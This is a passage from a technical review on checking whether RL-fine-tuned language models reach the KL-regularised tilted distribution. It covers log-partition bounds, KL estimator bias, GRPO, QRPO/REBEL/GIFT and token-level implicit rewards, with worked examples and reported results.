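Zhao and colleagues' method improves on this estimate by concentrating on partial responses that seem likely to earn a high reward. They write the weight on a response as exp(βr), so their β is the inverse of the one used here. In the present notation, the steps are:

1. Make K copies of the prompt and extend each by one token, drawn from a proposal distribution q. The reference can serve as q.
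2. Give each copy the weight

   w_t = π_ref(y_t|x, y₁ … y_{t−1})/q(y_t|x, y₁ … y_{t−1}) × ψ_t/ψ_{t−1}

Here ψ_t is the "twist", a learned estimate of the average of exp(r/β) over all the ways the reference might finish the partial response, with ψ₀ = 1.
3. Draw K new copies from the current ones, with replacement and in proportion to the weights, so that copies of high-weight partial responses tend to replace low-weight ones.
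4. Repeat until the last token, where the true exp(r/β) replaces the twist.
5. Average the K weights at each position and multiply these averages together.

The product is an unbiased estimate of Z even if the twists are inaccurate, because the calculation uses the true reward at the end. Inaccurate twists only make the estimate noisier. The logarithm of a noisy estimate is too low on average, so averaging the logarithm over many runs gives a lower bound on log Z.

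The upper bound requires one exact sample from π*, which becomes one of the K copies. Every round of resampling keeps at least one copy of this sample, and the other K − 1 copies proceed as before. The average logarithm of the product is then at least log Z. Both bounds approach log Z as K grows, so a small gap between them shows that K is large enough.

In the three-response example, the bounds move closer to the true value of 1.03 as K increases. With the reference as the proposal and no resampling, they are 0.70 and 1.35 for K = 1, and 0.84 and 1.21 for K = 2.

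Rejection sampling can produce exact samples from π* by generating responses from the reference and keeping each with probability proportional to exp(r/β). This is practical only if the reference produces high-reward responses fairly often, which limits the method at small β.

In one test, Zhao and colleagues targeted stories that a classifier rated more than 99% likely to be toxic. Rejection sampling could take hundreds of thousands of attempts to find one. Simple averaging over reference samples generally found none, while resampling with learned twists eventually gave tight bounds. When the twists were also used to choose tokens, the bounds were tight with far fewer copies.

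### How far PPO policies were from the optimum

Zhao and colleagues used these bounds to evaluate policies on three tasks. The first was to continue "Once upon a time, there was a" with a toxic story, using a 33-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. The second was to continue "I bought this" as a one-star review, using GPT-2 Medium. The third, infilling, was to write 15 tokens that lead into a given 10-token continuation, again using the story model.

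In each task, exp(r/β) was a probability, such as the classifier's probability that a story is toxic, which is equivalent to using the log-probability as the reward with a β of 1. The tilted distribution was therefore a Bayesian posterior, such as the reference model's distribution over stories given that the story is toxic.

The table compares PPO with distributional policy gradient (DPG), which trains a policy to minimise KL(π*‖π), and with four methods that use learned twists to adjust the reference model's token probabilities. Lower values are better. The infilling figures average over 2,000 continuations.

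| Method | Toxic, KL(π‖π*) | Toxic, KL(π*‖π) | Sentiment, KL(π‖π*) | Sentiment, KL(π*‖π) | Infilling, KL(π‖π*) | Infilling, KL(π*‖π) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.98 | 1.32 | 1.04 | 0.87 | 19.37 | 14.07 |
| DPG | 1.09 | 1.12 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 13.27 | 4.90 |
| Contrastive twists | 1.11 | 1.07 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 23.93 | 8.87 |
| Soft Q-learning twists | 1.52 | 1.42 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 31.35 | 14.96 |
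| SIXO twists | 1.71 | 1.98 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 20.34 | 7.43 |
| FUDGE twists | 3.24 | 2.00 | 1.01 | 0.77 | 60.93 | 19.85 |

On toxic stories, PPO had the lowest KL(π‖π*), the divergence it tries to minimise, at 0.98. The log-ratios of its stories were therefore on average 0.98 above their predicted values, a factor of about 2.7 in probability. PPO's KL(π*‖π) was higher than that of DPG or contrastive twists, so it covered the range of toxic stories less well.

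DPG had a lower KL(π‖π*) than PPO on the other two tasks, even though DPG minimises the opposite divergence. If both methods trained the same network, PPO did not find the best policy the network could represent. The evidence from the sentiment task is weak because PPO's figure has an error of ±0.31. The gap on infilling is much larger than the errors, but DPG had an advantage because it trained on exact samples from the posterior, while PPO trained only on its own samples. Infilling was also much harder, since one network had to learn a different posterior for each continuation.

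These 2024 results come from models far smaller than current ones, trained with an unusually large β. They show that PPO could come fairly close to the tilted distribution on simple tasks but miss it by a wide margin on a harder one. A new test should also report the untrained reference's divergence from the tilted distribution, KL(π_ref‖π*), which equals log Z minus the reference's average r/β. A remaining divergence of 1 after training is good if the reference's divergence was 20, but poor if it was 1.5.

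### A test on a 2026 model

In *Potential emergence in LLM agents*, Song and Zhu (2026) came closest to a direct test. They trained Qwen3.5-9B to choose the next step in two tasks. In one, it chose which of seven safety tests to run next. In the other, it chose among four nearby checkpoints in the audit of a physics calculation. Each choice had a fixed reward that the prompt did not reveal.

Responses that express the same choice earn the same reward, so π* multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. The formula for π* therefore also applies to the total probability of a choice, which Song and Zhu estimated from 4,096 responses per prompt. This estimate doesn't require log-probabilities, but it can't show whether different wordings of one choice kept their relative probabilities.

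Training had eight rounds, each with a β of 0.375 and the previous round's model as its reference. If every round reached its optimum, the tilts would multiply, and the final model would match one trained in a single round with a β of 0.375/8, or about 0.047.

The policies moved only about a third as far as predicted. The slope of the log-ratio against reward was 33% of the theoretical slope in the safety task and 29% in the physics task, which corresponds to a β of 3.04 and 3.45 times the nominal value. After Song and Zhu fitted this one factor for each task, the predicted changes in probability correlated with the measured changes at 0.76 in the safety task and 0.89 in the physics task.

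These correlations test whether probability moved towards the right choices in the right proportions. They don't test the slope, because the fitted factor has already corrected for it. A correlation of 0.76 leaves 42% of the variance unexplained. Much of this misfit is probably real, because the rewards were known exactly and the standard error of each estimated probability was at most 0.8 percentage points. Pooling the prompts is safe here because the changes in probability add up to zero within each prompt.

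Further runs on the safety task link the low slope to insufficient training. Multiplying the product of the learning rate and the number of steps per round by eight, with the same β, lowered the fitted factor to about 1. The factor was also close to 1 with the original amount of training when β was at least 1.5, where the predicted shift is smaller.

The relation was weaker on prompts outside the training set. On six new versions of the safety prompts, with changes to details such as wording or answer codes, the average reward rose less than on the original prompts. Training on the safety task had almost no effect on choices in the physics task.

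### Checking success rates when rewards are 0 or 1

For rewards of 0 and 1, Dymetman's formulas give a simple check that requires neither log-probabilities nor log Z. If the reference answers a prompt correctly with probability p₀, the optimal policy does so with probability

p* = p₀ exp(1/β) / (1 − p₀ + p₀ exp(1/β))

The log-odds of a correct answer, log(p/(1 − p)), therefore rise by exactly 1/β on every prompt. For example, a rise from 10% to 90% implies a β of 0.23, while a rise from 50% to 90% implies a β of 0.46. The same gain in percentage points can also imply different values of β, depending on the starting accuracy.

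A tester should calculate the change separately for each prompt, since the formula doesn't apply to a benchmark's average accuracy. The check works best at fairly large β. At a β of 0.1, a prompt with a 10% success rate before training should end at 99.96%, and distinguishing this from 99.9% takes many thousands of samples. Passing the check doesn't confirm the prediction, because a policy can have the right success rate while giving nearly all of that probability to one correct answer.

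### Stopping early and clipping

Stopping early can bend the line as well as flatten it. Suppose a policy has one adjustable score for each response and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A small training step changes each score in proportion to

π(y) × [R(y) − average R], where R(y) = r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y))

The log-ratios of rare responses therefore change slowly, even when their rewards are high. In the three-response example, the initial changes are proportional to −0.35, 0.09 and 0.26. The gap between the first two log-ratios grows more than twice as fast as the gap between the last two, even though the reward differences are equal. An undertrained policy is therefore not the same as the optimum for a larger β, which may explain part of the misfit that remained in Song and Zhu's test.

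The same process can concentrate probability on a few correct answers. Dymetman shows this with a model of three-token sequences, which count as correct if the first and last tokens match. The model can represent any distribution over the 27 possible sequences, and its gradients are exact. At small β, training from the reference still collapsed the model onto a few sequences, because the strong early push towards correctness dominated the training path.

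Clipping can also slow a policy's progress. If β is 0.1 and two one-token responses differ in reward by 1, their log-ratios should end up differing by 10. Raising one token's log-probability by 10 would take about 55 batches at PPO's usual clipping limit of 20% per batch. Clipping can't explain the low slopes in Song and Zhu's main runs, because they updated the policy only once on each batch, before its probabilities could reach the limit.

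Clipping may also shift the final distribution. Song and Zhu cite work in which clipping reduced the variety of a model's outputs even when rewards were random. Training on random rewards could therefore serve as a control. If the rewards are unrelated to the responses, the optimal policy is the reference policy and every log-ratio should stay at zero, so any systematic drift comes from the algorithm.

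### Prompts whose rewards barely vary

Because GRPO scores responses relative to one another, the reward contributes nothing to the update if all the responses to a prompt get the same reward. With five responses per prompt and a success rate of 1%, all five fail 95% of the time.

The theory predicts the same rise in log-odds whether or not training ever produces a correct answer. In the earlier example with one correct response in a million and a β of 0.05, the optimal policy succeeds 99.8% of the time. A real run would almost never sample a correct response to that prompt, so any improvement would have to come from training on other prompts. Prompts that the reference model nearly always solves have the same problem, because training rarely samples a wrong answer to them. A test should therefore report results separately for prompts with different initial success rates.

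GRPO usually also divides the difference between each reward and the group average by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. For a 0-or-1 reward and a current success rate of p, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), so the predicted gap in log-ratio between correct and wrong answers becomes 1/(β√(p(1 − p))). The gap is 2/β at a success rate of 50% and about 10/β at 99%, so no single slope fits all prompts.

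*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) derives GRPO's optimal policy from the reference policy, the previous policy and the success probability. It proves that, under mild assumptions, the success probability converges to a fixed point over repeated updates. A tester should compare a GRPO policy with this optimum unless the run omitted the division, as Song and Zhu's run did.

### Incorrect KL gradients

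Training programs estimate the KL penalty from sampled tokens, and an accurate estimate of its value can still give the wrong gradient. *A Comedy of Estimators* compares two common estimators, k1 = −log u and k3 = u − 1 − log u, where u = π_ref/π for a sampled token. Both are correct on average, and k3 is often less noisy. A program can subtract the estimate from the reward or add it to the loss.

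| Estimator | Where the program uses it | Gradient | Training with fresh samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | Reward | Unbiased | Stable |
| k1 | Loss | Biased, zero on average | Unstable |
| k3 | Reward | Biased | Collapsed |
| k3 | Loss | Biased | Stable |

With k1 in the loss, the penalty has no effect on average at any β, so training does not steer the policy toward the tilted distribution for the stated β. In runs on mathematics problems, training this way was unstable at two of the four values of β tested with Qwen2.5-7B and at three of the four tested with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

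GRPO popularised k3 in the loss, which is stable but leads to a different optimum. For a one-token response, its average gradient is that of KL(π_ref‖π) instead of KL(π‖π_ref). Training stops changing the policy when r + βπ_ref/π is the same for every response. If c is this common value, then

π(y)/π_ref(y) = β/(c − r(y))

The log-ratio is therefore a curved function of reward. In the three-response example, the gaps between neighbouring log-ratios are 0.55 and 1.34 instead of both being 1. The curve can't be detected when rewards are only 0 or 1, but the success rate still differs from the standard formula's prediction. At a β of 0.1, a prompt that starts at 10% success reaches 91%, while the standard formula predicts 99.96%. These figures assume that GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation.

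The unbiased version subtracts k1 from the reward, as Song and Zhu did. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, it produced models that performed better on familiar and unfamiliar tasks. Those results concern accuracy, so they don't show that the log-ratios were closer to the prediction.

The k1 method is unbiased only if the samples come from the current policy. In *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm*, Tang, Cohen and colleagues (2025) sampled from the reference policy instead, on a small problem with a known optimum π*. A standard policy gradient with a KL penalty generally failed to converge to π*. Their method converged by using the fact that r − β log(π/π_ref) must be constant at the optimum. Systems that generate responses while training continues can have a milder form of this problem, because their samples may come from an older policy.

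Small problems are also a good way to check training code before testing a large model. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) uses policies with 100 possible responses, which is few enough to compute the exact gradient and compare each estimate with it.

### Training without a KL penalty

As β approaches zero, the predicted slope 1/β grows without limit, so a model trained without a penalty has no finite slope to test. If the rewards are also 0 or 1, there is no single optimum. Dymetman points out that a policy that always gives the same correct answer has the same average reward as one that produces every correct answer in the reference's proportions. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that several methods in this setting maximise an increasing function of the success probability. Such an objective doesn't determine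 how the policy should divide probability among the correct answers.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward itself pushes policies to concentrate on a few outcomes, and that a KL penalty only opposes this pressure. It proposes dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome. Without a KL penalty, this makes probabilities proportional to rewards, so the log-ratio formula doesn't apply to a model trained this way either.

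A very small positive β does select one distribution. As β approaches zero, the tilted distribution approaches the reference restricted to correct answers, which Dymetman calls the filtered model. In this limit, all correct answers have the same log-ratio, −log p₀, where p₀ is the reference's probability of answering correctly. If the reference was right 10% of the time, the log-ratio is 2.30.

A tester can use the filtered model, π_f, as a benchmark for a policy trained without a penalty, although the theory doesn't predict that training will reach it. KL(π‖π_f) is infinite if the policy can ever give a wrong answer. The opposite direction is finite for ordinary language models and easy to estimate:

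KL(π_f‖π) = −log p₀ − average log-ratio of the reference's correct answers

Sampling answers from the reference model and keeping only the correct ones gives exact samples from the filtered model. If some of these samples have log-ratios far below the rest, training has favoured some correct answers over others with the same reward.

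## Testing the slope and the constant

Correct order and a high correlation don't test β, because the tilted distributions for a given reward make the log-probability ratio a perfect straight line against reward at every β. If training at a β of 0.1 produced the tilted distribution for a β of 0.3, only the slope would show the error, because it would be 3.3 instead of 10. Song and Zhu's policies had this kind of error.

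Checking the slope of a single model requires the training reward in its original units, because multiplying the reward and β by the same number leaves the optimal policy unchanged. A DPO model trained on single labels has no such units. A tester can avoid this problem by comparing models trained at several values of β. The usual regression can't test log Z, because it fits a separate constant for each prompt, but a tester can do so by choosing a reward for which log Z is known in advance.

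### Comparing models trained at different values of β

If a policy π is the exact tilted distribution at β, its log-ratio is r/β minus a constant. Multiplying the log-ratio by a number λ gives λr/β minus another constant, which is the pattern for a penalty of β/λ. The tilted distribution at β/λ is therefore

π_ref(y|x) × (π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))^λ / C(x)

where C(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, prove this result. A λ of 0 gives the reference, a λ of 1 gives π, and a larger λ corresponds to a smaller β. In the three-response example, the optimum at a β of 1 has probabilities of 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529. Setting λ to 0.5 turns these into 0.325, 0.322 and 0.353, the same values as the direct calculation at a β of 2.

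The reward doesn't appear in this formula, so the test also works for DPO models. The tester trains two models from the same reference, one at β and one at β/λ, and computes both log-ratios for the same responses. For each prompt, a plot of the second log-ratio against the first should have a slope of λ. C(x) affects only the intercept, so the tester doesn't need to calculate it.

If reward scores are available, a better method is to fit each model's log-ratios to the scores and divide one slope by the other. The result should be λ even if the scores are noisy or in unknown units, because both slopes are then wrong by the same factor.

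This test shows whether log-ratios scale with 1/β, but not whether they track the intended reward. Two models that favoured long answers in proportion to 1/β would pass.

Song and Zhu's runs on the safety task amount to a failed test of this kind. With the original amount of training, cutting β from 1.5 to 0.375 made the slope only about a third steeper, when it should have become four times as steep.

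### Decoding-time realignment

Liu and colleagues wanted to find a good β without training a new model for every candidate. Generating text from the exact mixture would require C(x), a sum over all possible responses, so they mixed the two models one token at a time. At each step, they added λ times the fine-tuned model's pre-softmax scores to (1 − λ) times the reference model's, then applied the softmax to the result. This is an approximation because it normalises at every token instead of once per response.

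Running two models doubles the time and memory needed to generate text. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) avoids this by training a single model to imitate the mixture's next-token probabilities. That model can't be used in place of one retrained at β/λ, because its training target is the mixture itself.

Liu and colleagues compared mixtures with models retrained from scratch at the matching β. In the simplest task, they used PPO with a β of 0.1 to train a small model to write summaries, with a reward of 0 for summaries between 40 and 50 tokens long and −1 for all others. The mixtures and the retrained models had similar average rewards and length distributions across the values of λ.

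This reward has two levels that are 1 apart, so the log-odds check for 0-or-1 rewards would also have applied. The predicted rise in log-odds is 10λ, which is 1 when λ is 0.1, and a few thousand samples would be enough to measure it.

The second task used a learned reward for summaries of Reddit posts, with β again at 0.1 and λ between 0.5 and 10. The language model PaLM 2 judged summaries of 1,000 posts. Mixtures and retrained models had similar win rates, even for λ above 1, where the mixture extrapolates beyond the trained model.

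Liu and colleagues also used a finer measure, counting how often each model gave the preferred summary in a labelled pair the higher average log-probability per token. The mixture and the retrained models agreed closely at small λ, but the gap grew as λ increased. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the mixture, which is a poor approximation when it extrapolates. The gap could also come from the retrained models, which may have fallen short of their optimum at small β, as Song and Zhu's did.

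Mixing experiments on the 7-billion-parameter chat model Zephyr suggested that doubling β from 0.1 to 0.2 would barely change its score on the chat benchmark MT-Bench. A model retrained with β = 0.2 confirmed this, scoring 7.23 out of 10 compared with 7.37 for the original. In theory, the two models' slopes differ by a factor of two, so such similar scores show that a chat benchmark is far too insensitive to test the slope.

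All of these comparisons are of rewards, lengths, win rates and rankings. Computing log-ratios for a fixed set of summaries under the same models would test the scaling directly, without the token-by-token approximation.

### A reward with a known constant

Z(x) is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's responses, so it depends only on how their rewards are distributed. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) use this fact in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* to choose a reward with a known Z. They calculate that when rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and β is 0.1, a usable estimate of Z would take about 10⁴⁰ samples per prompt.

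Their solution replaces the reward of a response with its quantile q, the share of reference samples whose reward is no higher. A response that beats 90% of the reference's responses has a q of 0.9. If there are no ties, 10% of reference samples have a q below 0.1, 20% have a q below 0.2, and so on, so q is uniform between 0 and 1. The average of exp(q/β) is then an integral:

Z = ∫₀¹ exp(t/β) dt = β(e^(1/β) − 1)

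Z is the same for every prompt. When β is 0.1, Z is 2,202.5 and log Z is 7.70, so the predicted log-ratio is 10q − 7.70.

| β | log Z | Log-ratio of a median response | Log-ratio of the best response | Share of reference responses that gain probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | −0.04 | 0.46 | 46% |
| 0.1 | 7.70 | −2.70 | 2.30 | 23% |
| 0.01 | 95.4 | −45.4 | 4.61 | 4.6% |
| 0.001 | 993.1 | −493.1 | 6.91 | 0.7% |

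At small β, the best response becomes about 1/β times as likely, while a median response becomes almost impossible. At β = 0.001, the log-probability of a 200-token median response would have to fall by about 2.5 per token.

When all prompts share the same constant, the tester can pool responses to different prompts. These should all fall on one line, whose slope and intercept are fixed before training.

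If the line had the right slope for every possible response, its intercept would have to be −log Z, because probabilities add up to one. But a test uses only a sample of responses. If the sample has the right slope and the wrong intercept, some responses outside it must be off the line. Comparing the intercept with a known value of −log Z would therefore detect a policy that had lost half of the good solutions, an error that would be missed if the intercept were fitted to the sample.

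Ties in reward change the constant. If a program marks answers right or wrong and the reference is right half the time, wrong answers have a q of 0.5 and right answers have a q of 1. At a β of 0.1, log Z is then 9.31, compared with 7.70 without ties. When a reward has only a few possible values, Matrenok and colleagues recommend estimating how often each occurs and calculating Z from those frequencies.

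The quantile is also an estimate. With n reference samples, its standard error is √(q(1 − q)/n), and dividing this by β gives the standard error of the predicted log-ratio. For a median response with β = 0.1, that error is 1.1 with 20 samples and 0.16 with 1,000. With β = 0.001, the error is 16 even with 1,000 samples, so the test is practical only at fairly large β.

Z is also known when the reward is some other function of the quantile. With log q as the reward, Z is β/(1 + β), and the optimum is the distribution of the best of N reference samples, where N is 1 + 1/β. At a β of 0.1, a tester can draw an exact sample from the tilted distribution π* by generating 11 responses from the reference and keeping the one with the highest reward. The tester can use such samples to estimate KL(π*‖π), which is 1.49 before training. In preliminary experiments, Matrenok and colleagues found that log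 q gave slightly worse models than q.

### Training on the prediction itself

Three methods turn the formula into a training loss that is zero when the fit is perfect. One is QRPO, by Matrenok and colleagues. *REBEL* (Gao, Chang and colleagues, 2024) fits the difference between two responses, and *GIFT* (Wang, 2025) fits standardised values for a group of responses. In the table, ℓ is the log-ratio, and z(·) means subtracting the average for the prompt and dividing by the standard deviation.

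| Method | Loss | What a loss of zero fixes |
|---|---|---|
| QRPO | (q − β log Z − βℓ)² | Straight line, slope and constant |
| REBEL | ((ℓ₁ − ℓ₂)/η − (r₁ − r₂))² | Straight line and slope |
| GIFT | (z(r) − z(ℓ))² | Straight line only |

The predicted slope in REBEL is η, which is equivalent to 1/β. REBEL trains in rounds, and ℓ compares each round's policy with the previous round's, so the slopes of successive rounds add up.

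GIFT's loss contains neither β nor Z. Wang proves that an exact fit is a tilted distribution whose β can differ from prompt to prompt. This β is the standard deviation of the rewards divided by that of the log-ratios. GIFT can therefore serve as a control for whether the log-ratio is linear in reward, but not for whether the slope has a preset value. A test should also use the same reward as the training run, which in Wang's chat experiments was the reward model's score divided by the square root of the response's length.

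The methods also treat samples from the current policy differently. GIFT's gradient includes a term that lowers the probability of responses with a large mismatch. The policy can then reduce its loss by avoiding those responses instead of correcting their log-ratios, so Matrenok and colleagues leave this term out. A GIFT model's fit may therefore look better on its own samples than on other text.

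### Reported results and fit

Matrenok and colleagues trained 225 models with each of four algorithms. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on Magpie-Air, a dataset of synthetic conversations, QRPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 50.6% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 47.7% for DPO and 46.3% for REBEL. On programming problems, QRPO's solutions passed 32.7% of test cases on average, while DPO's passed 30.2%.

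Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts. With GPT-4 as the judge, REBEL's summaries beat human-written ones 70.2% of the time, compared with 67.4% for PPO and 53.7% for DPO. In Wang's chat experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model, GIFT had a length-controlled win rate of 48.8%, compared with 35.3% for GRPO.

These scores are weak evidence about the fit, because the best models often came from runs with extreme predicted log-ratios. Matrenok and colleagues' best Llama model on Magpie-Air used a β of 0.0003, at which the predicted log-ratio of a median response is about −1,660. They selected its checkpoint from step 160 of about 764. Their best REBEL model on the same data used a β of 0.000001, so a reward difference of 0.01 should produce a log-ratio difference of 10,000. Very probably neither model came close to its predicted distribution.

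The most relevant measurement comes from a QRPO run with a β of 0.1. Matrenok and colleagues tracked the average log-ratios of preferred and rejected responses from a preference dataset, using prompts from the evaluation set. The preferred responses had an average quantile of about 0.91 and the rejected ones about 0.45, so the formula predicts average log-ratios of 1.4 and −3.2. At the end of training, the measured average was positive for the preferred responses and negative for the rejected ones, as predicted. Comparing the measured values with the predicted ones would also test the size of the shift, though errors on individual responses could still cancel out in the averages.

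At values of β from 0.0001 to 0.01, both averages fell. This is also consistent with the formula, since a response must reach the 0.954 quantile to gain probability at a β of 0.01, and a higher quantile at smaller β. They also report a fall for responses sampled from the reference, but this is weak evidence because that average can't be positive for any policy.

Matrenok and colleagues also plotted the implicit reward of each model's own responses against length. It rose with length for DPO but showed a much weaker trend for QRPO and REBEL. The reward model they used had been designed to limit the advantage of long answers, so a policy that follows its scores should show a weak trend.

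The test still requires measuring residuals from the predicted line on unseen responses. Matrenok and colleagues don't report these residuals, and neither does Wang's main text, which gives accuracies and win rates instead. Gao and colleagues' theory assumes a small average squared error on new pairs from the same distribution as the training pairs, and they cite a plot of the regression as evidence that this is reasonable. But they warn that a small average error almost certainly doesn't mean a small error on every response.

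### Using a regression loss as a positive control

A model trained directly on the formula shows how closely a given network can fit it with a given amount of data. Large residuals in a PPO model could come from PPO or from a network that can't fit the reward any better. To find out which, a tester can train a second model from the same reference with QRPO, using the quantile reward and the same β for both models, and score both on the same unseen responses. If the QRPO model has much smaller residuals, the network can fit the reward better, and the PPO training caused the large residuals.

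At a β of 0.1, the QRPO loss on unseen samples from the reference model is 0.156 for an untrained model, whose log-ratios are all zero, and 0 for an exact fit. A loss of 0.016 on these samples would therefore mean that training had removed about 90% of the squared error.

These figures assume exact quantiles. Estimating each quantile from n reference samples adds an average of 1/(6n) to the loss. With one sample, as in Matrenok and colleagues' runs on Magpie-Air, the added loss is 0.167, so even a perfect model would have a higher loss than the untrained model has with exact quantiles. One sample can be enough for training, because the errors average out over many prompts. With 100 samples, the added loss is 0.0017, which is small enough for a test.

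If the control also has large residuals on unseen responses, the tester should check its residuals on the training responses. Small residuals there would mean the network fits the responses it has seen but doesn't generalise to new ones. Large residuals on both would suggest too little training or a reward that the network can't represent.

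## Testing token-by-token readings

The tests so far have treated each response as a unit, but a response's log-ratio is a sum with one term for each token. At an exact optimum, each term measures how much its token changed the prospect of reward, rather than the token's own reward. If the terms were token rewards, a tester could find the mistake in a wrong solution by looking for the lowest ones. Published tests against labelled errors suggest that ordinary DPO training recovers the change in prospect only roughly.

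### What a token's log-ratio measures at the optimum

Suppose a response earns its reward only when it is complete. The soft value of its first t tokens is

V_t = β log (average of exp(r(x, y)/β) over all the ways the reference might finish them)

Before the first token, V₀ is β log Z. After the last token, n, the response is complete, so V_n is its reward.

The derivation takes two steps. First add up the tilted distribution over every response that starts with the same t tokens, which gives the probability of that beginning:

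π*(y₁ … y_t|x) = π_ref(y₁ … y_t|x) exp(V_t/β)/Z

Then divide by the same expression for the first t − 1 tokens. Z cancels, and the left side becomes the probability of the next token. Taking logarithms gives

log π*(y_t|x, y₁ … y_{t−1}) − log π_ref(y_t|x, y₁ … y_{t−1}) = (V_t − V_{t−1})/β

A token's log-ratio is therefore the change in soft value the token causes, divided by β. In reinforcement learning, the advantage of an action is the value after it minus the value before it, so the log-ratio is an advantage, not a reward. Adding the log-ratios of all the tokens gives (V_n − V₀)/β, which equals r/β − log Z, the original prediction.

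*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) derives a more general form in which any token can receive a reward. β times a token's log-ratio then equals that token's reward plus the change in the soft value of the rewards still to come.

A token's log-ratio also depends on the alternatives at that position. Because probabilities add up to one, a token can score above zero only if some other token there scores below zero. A token to which the base model assigns 99% probability can't score above about 0.01, even if the answer would be wrong without it.

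### A two-token example

Suppose every response consists of two tokens, each either a or b, and the reference model gives all four strings the same probability. β is 1, and the reward is ln 9, or 2.197, for "bb" and 0 for the other strings. The average of exp(r) is (1 + 1 + 1 + 9)/4 = 3, so log Z is ln 3, or 1.099. If the first token is b, the average is (1 + 9)/2 = 5, so the soft value is ln 5, or 1.609. If the first token is a, the soft value is 0.

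| String | Reward | Tilted probability | Log-ratio of first token | Log-ratio of second token | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 0 | 0.083 | −1.099 | 0 | −1.099 |
| ab | 0 | 0.083 | −1.099 | 0 | −1.099 |
| ba | 0 | 0.083 | 0.511 | −1.609 | −1.099 |
| bb | 2.197 | 0.750 | 0.511 | 0.588 | 1.099 |

In "bb", the first b scores 0.511 and the second 0.588, although only the complete string receives a reward. In "ba", the first b also scores 0.511, although the string receives no reward. A token's score can't depend on later tokens, and after the first b the response could still have become "bb".

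The second token of "aa" and "ab" scores 0 because the first "a" has already ruled out the reward. Similarly, tokens after a fatal mistake in a long solution should score about 0, however bad they are.

The scores also depend on which tokens the reference is likely to produce next. Suppose the reference followed a first b with another b 99% of the time. The first b would then score 0.587 and the second only 0.009, because the second b would be almost certain after the first.

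Changing β changes how a response's total log-ratio is divided among its tokens. In the original example, the two b's have log-ratios of 0.056 and 0.104 when β is 10, but both have 0.693 when β is 0.1. Token log-ratios therefore don't scale with 1/β, as the differences between whole responses' log-ratios do. This is also why decoding-time realignment is an approximation.

### Why token rewards can't be recovered

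The training objective depends only on the total reward of each response, so moving reward between tokens doesn't change the optimal policy. In the example, a program could give a reward of ln 9 for the second b of "bb". It could also give ln 9 for a b in the first position and subtract it if an a follows. All four strings get the same totals under both schemes, so the optimal policy is the same. A b in the first position gets a reward of 0 under the first scheme and 2.197 under the second, but its log-ratio is 0.511 under both.

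If Φ is any function of the partial response that is zero once the response is complete, adding the change in Φ to each token's reward changes the total by −Φ(x), which is the same for every response to the prompt x. Rafailov and colleagues prove that any set of token rewards related in this way includes one equal to β times a policy's log-ratio. A perfectly trained model can therefore reveal the advantages, but not which tokens originally received reward.

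Real training adds another ambiguity, because DPO constrains only the difference between the totals of two responses. If the data compare only "bb" with "ba", the first b appears in both, so its log-ratio cancels and the loss is the same whether that token scores 0.511 or −2. In *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) call such token scores "weakly identified", since many ways of dividing a total between tokens fit the same labels.

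### Errors inserted into summaries

Rafailov and colleagues give a first demonstration with Pythia 2.8B, which they trained with DPO to summarise Reddit posts. In one post, a job applicant asked for a salary of 38,000 to 45,000 dollars and was offered 38,000 for an entry-level job. The researchers changed a correct summary so that it described an offer of 250,000 dollars for a management position, then coloured each token by β times its log-ratio. Both false statements stood out, while the scores of the other tokens changed little. In two more examples, the wrong words "busted knee" and "iPhone" also stood out.

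The evidence is qualitative, as Rafailov and colleagues acknowledge. Three examples are too few to show how often correct tokens stand out just as much. The inserted words are also improbable in their context, and a token's log-ratio tends to be noisier where the reference model is uncertain. Some of the contrast may therefore be unrelated to whether the words are true.

The management error stood out even though the summary already contained the salary error. This fits the advantage reading only if a second error lowers the reward further. If the salary error had already removed all the reward, the management error should have scored about zero.

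A second experiment used beam search to test the theory. At the optimum, β times the policy's log-probability for a partial response equals the soft value plus β times the reference's log-probability, minus a constant. Beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial responses at each step, should therefore also favour those with higher soft values. On 256 test prompts, searching with five beams raised the win rate against the preferred human summaries by 10 to 15 percentage points. With more beams, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell. This is weak evidence about token scores, because beam search can also help models without reward training.

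### Step scores learned from final answers

Mathematical solutions allow stricter tests because they divide into steps that people can mark as right or wrong. A process reward model scores each step, while an outcome reward model scores only the finished response. Step labels are expensive, so *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (Yuan, Li et al., 2024) proposed an implicit process reward model trained only on whether each solution's final answer is correct.

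Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained on 33,000 problems with eight solutions each. One version used a DPO loss to compare right solutions with wrong ones. Another used a cross-entropy loss to fit the whole-response implicit reward to each solution's label. Both used β = 0.05. A step's score is β times the sum of its tokens' log-ratios.

To justify the step scores, Yuan and colleagues prove that the running total of these scores is a soft value for the model's own implicit reward, so the result holds for any two language models, including untrained ones. The step scores are right only if the implicit reward tracks correctness on all the completions the reference model might write, and training covers only a few of them.

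Yuan and colleagues used best-of-N selection, in which they generated 4, 16 or 64 solutions to each problem, scored each by its lowest-scoring step, and kept the highest-scoring one. Averaged over three generating models, the chosen solution was correct 50.4% of the time with the DPO version and 48.4% with the cross-entropy version. Their implementation of Math-Shepherd, an explicit method that labels steps by sampling several completions from each one, reached 47.8% and needed about 39 times as much computation as the cross-entropy version.

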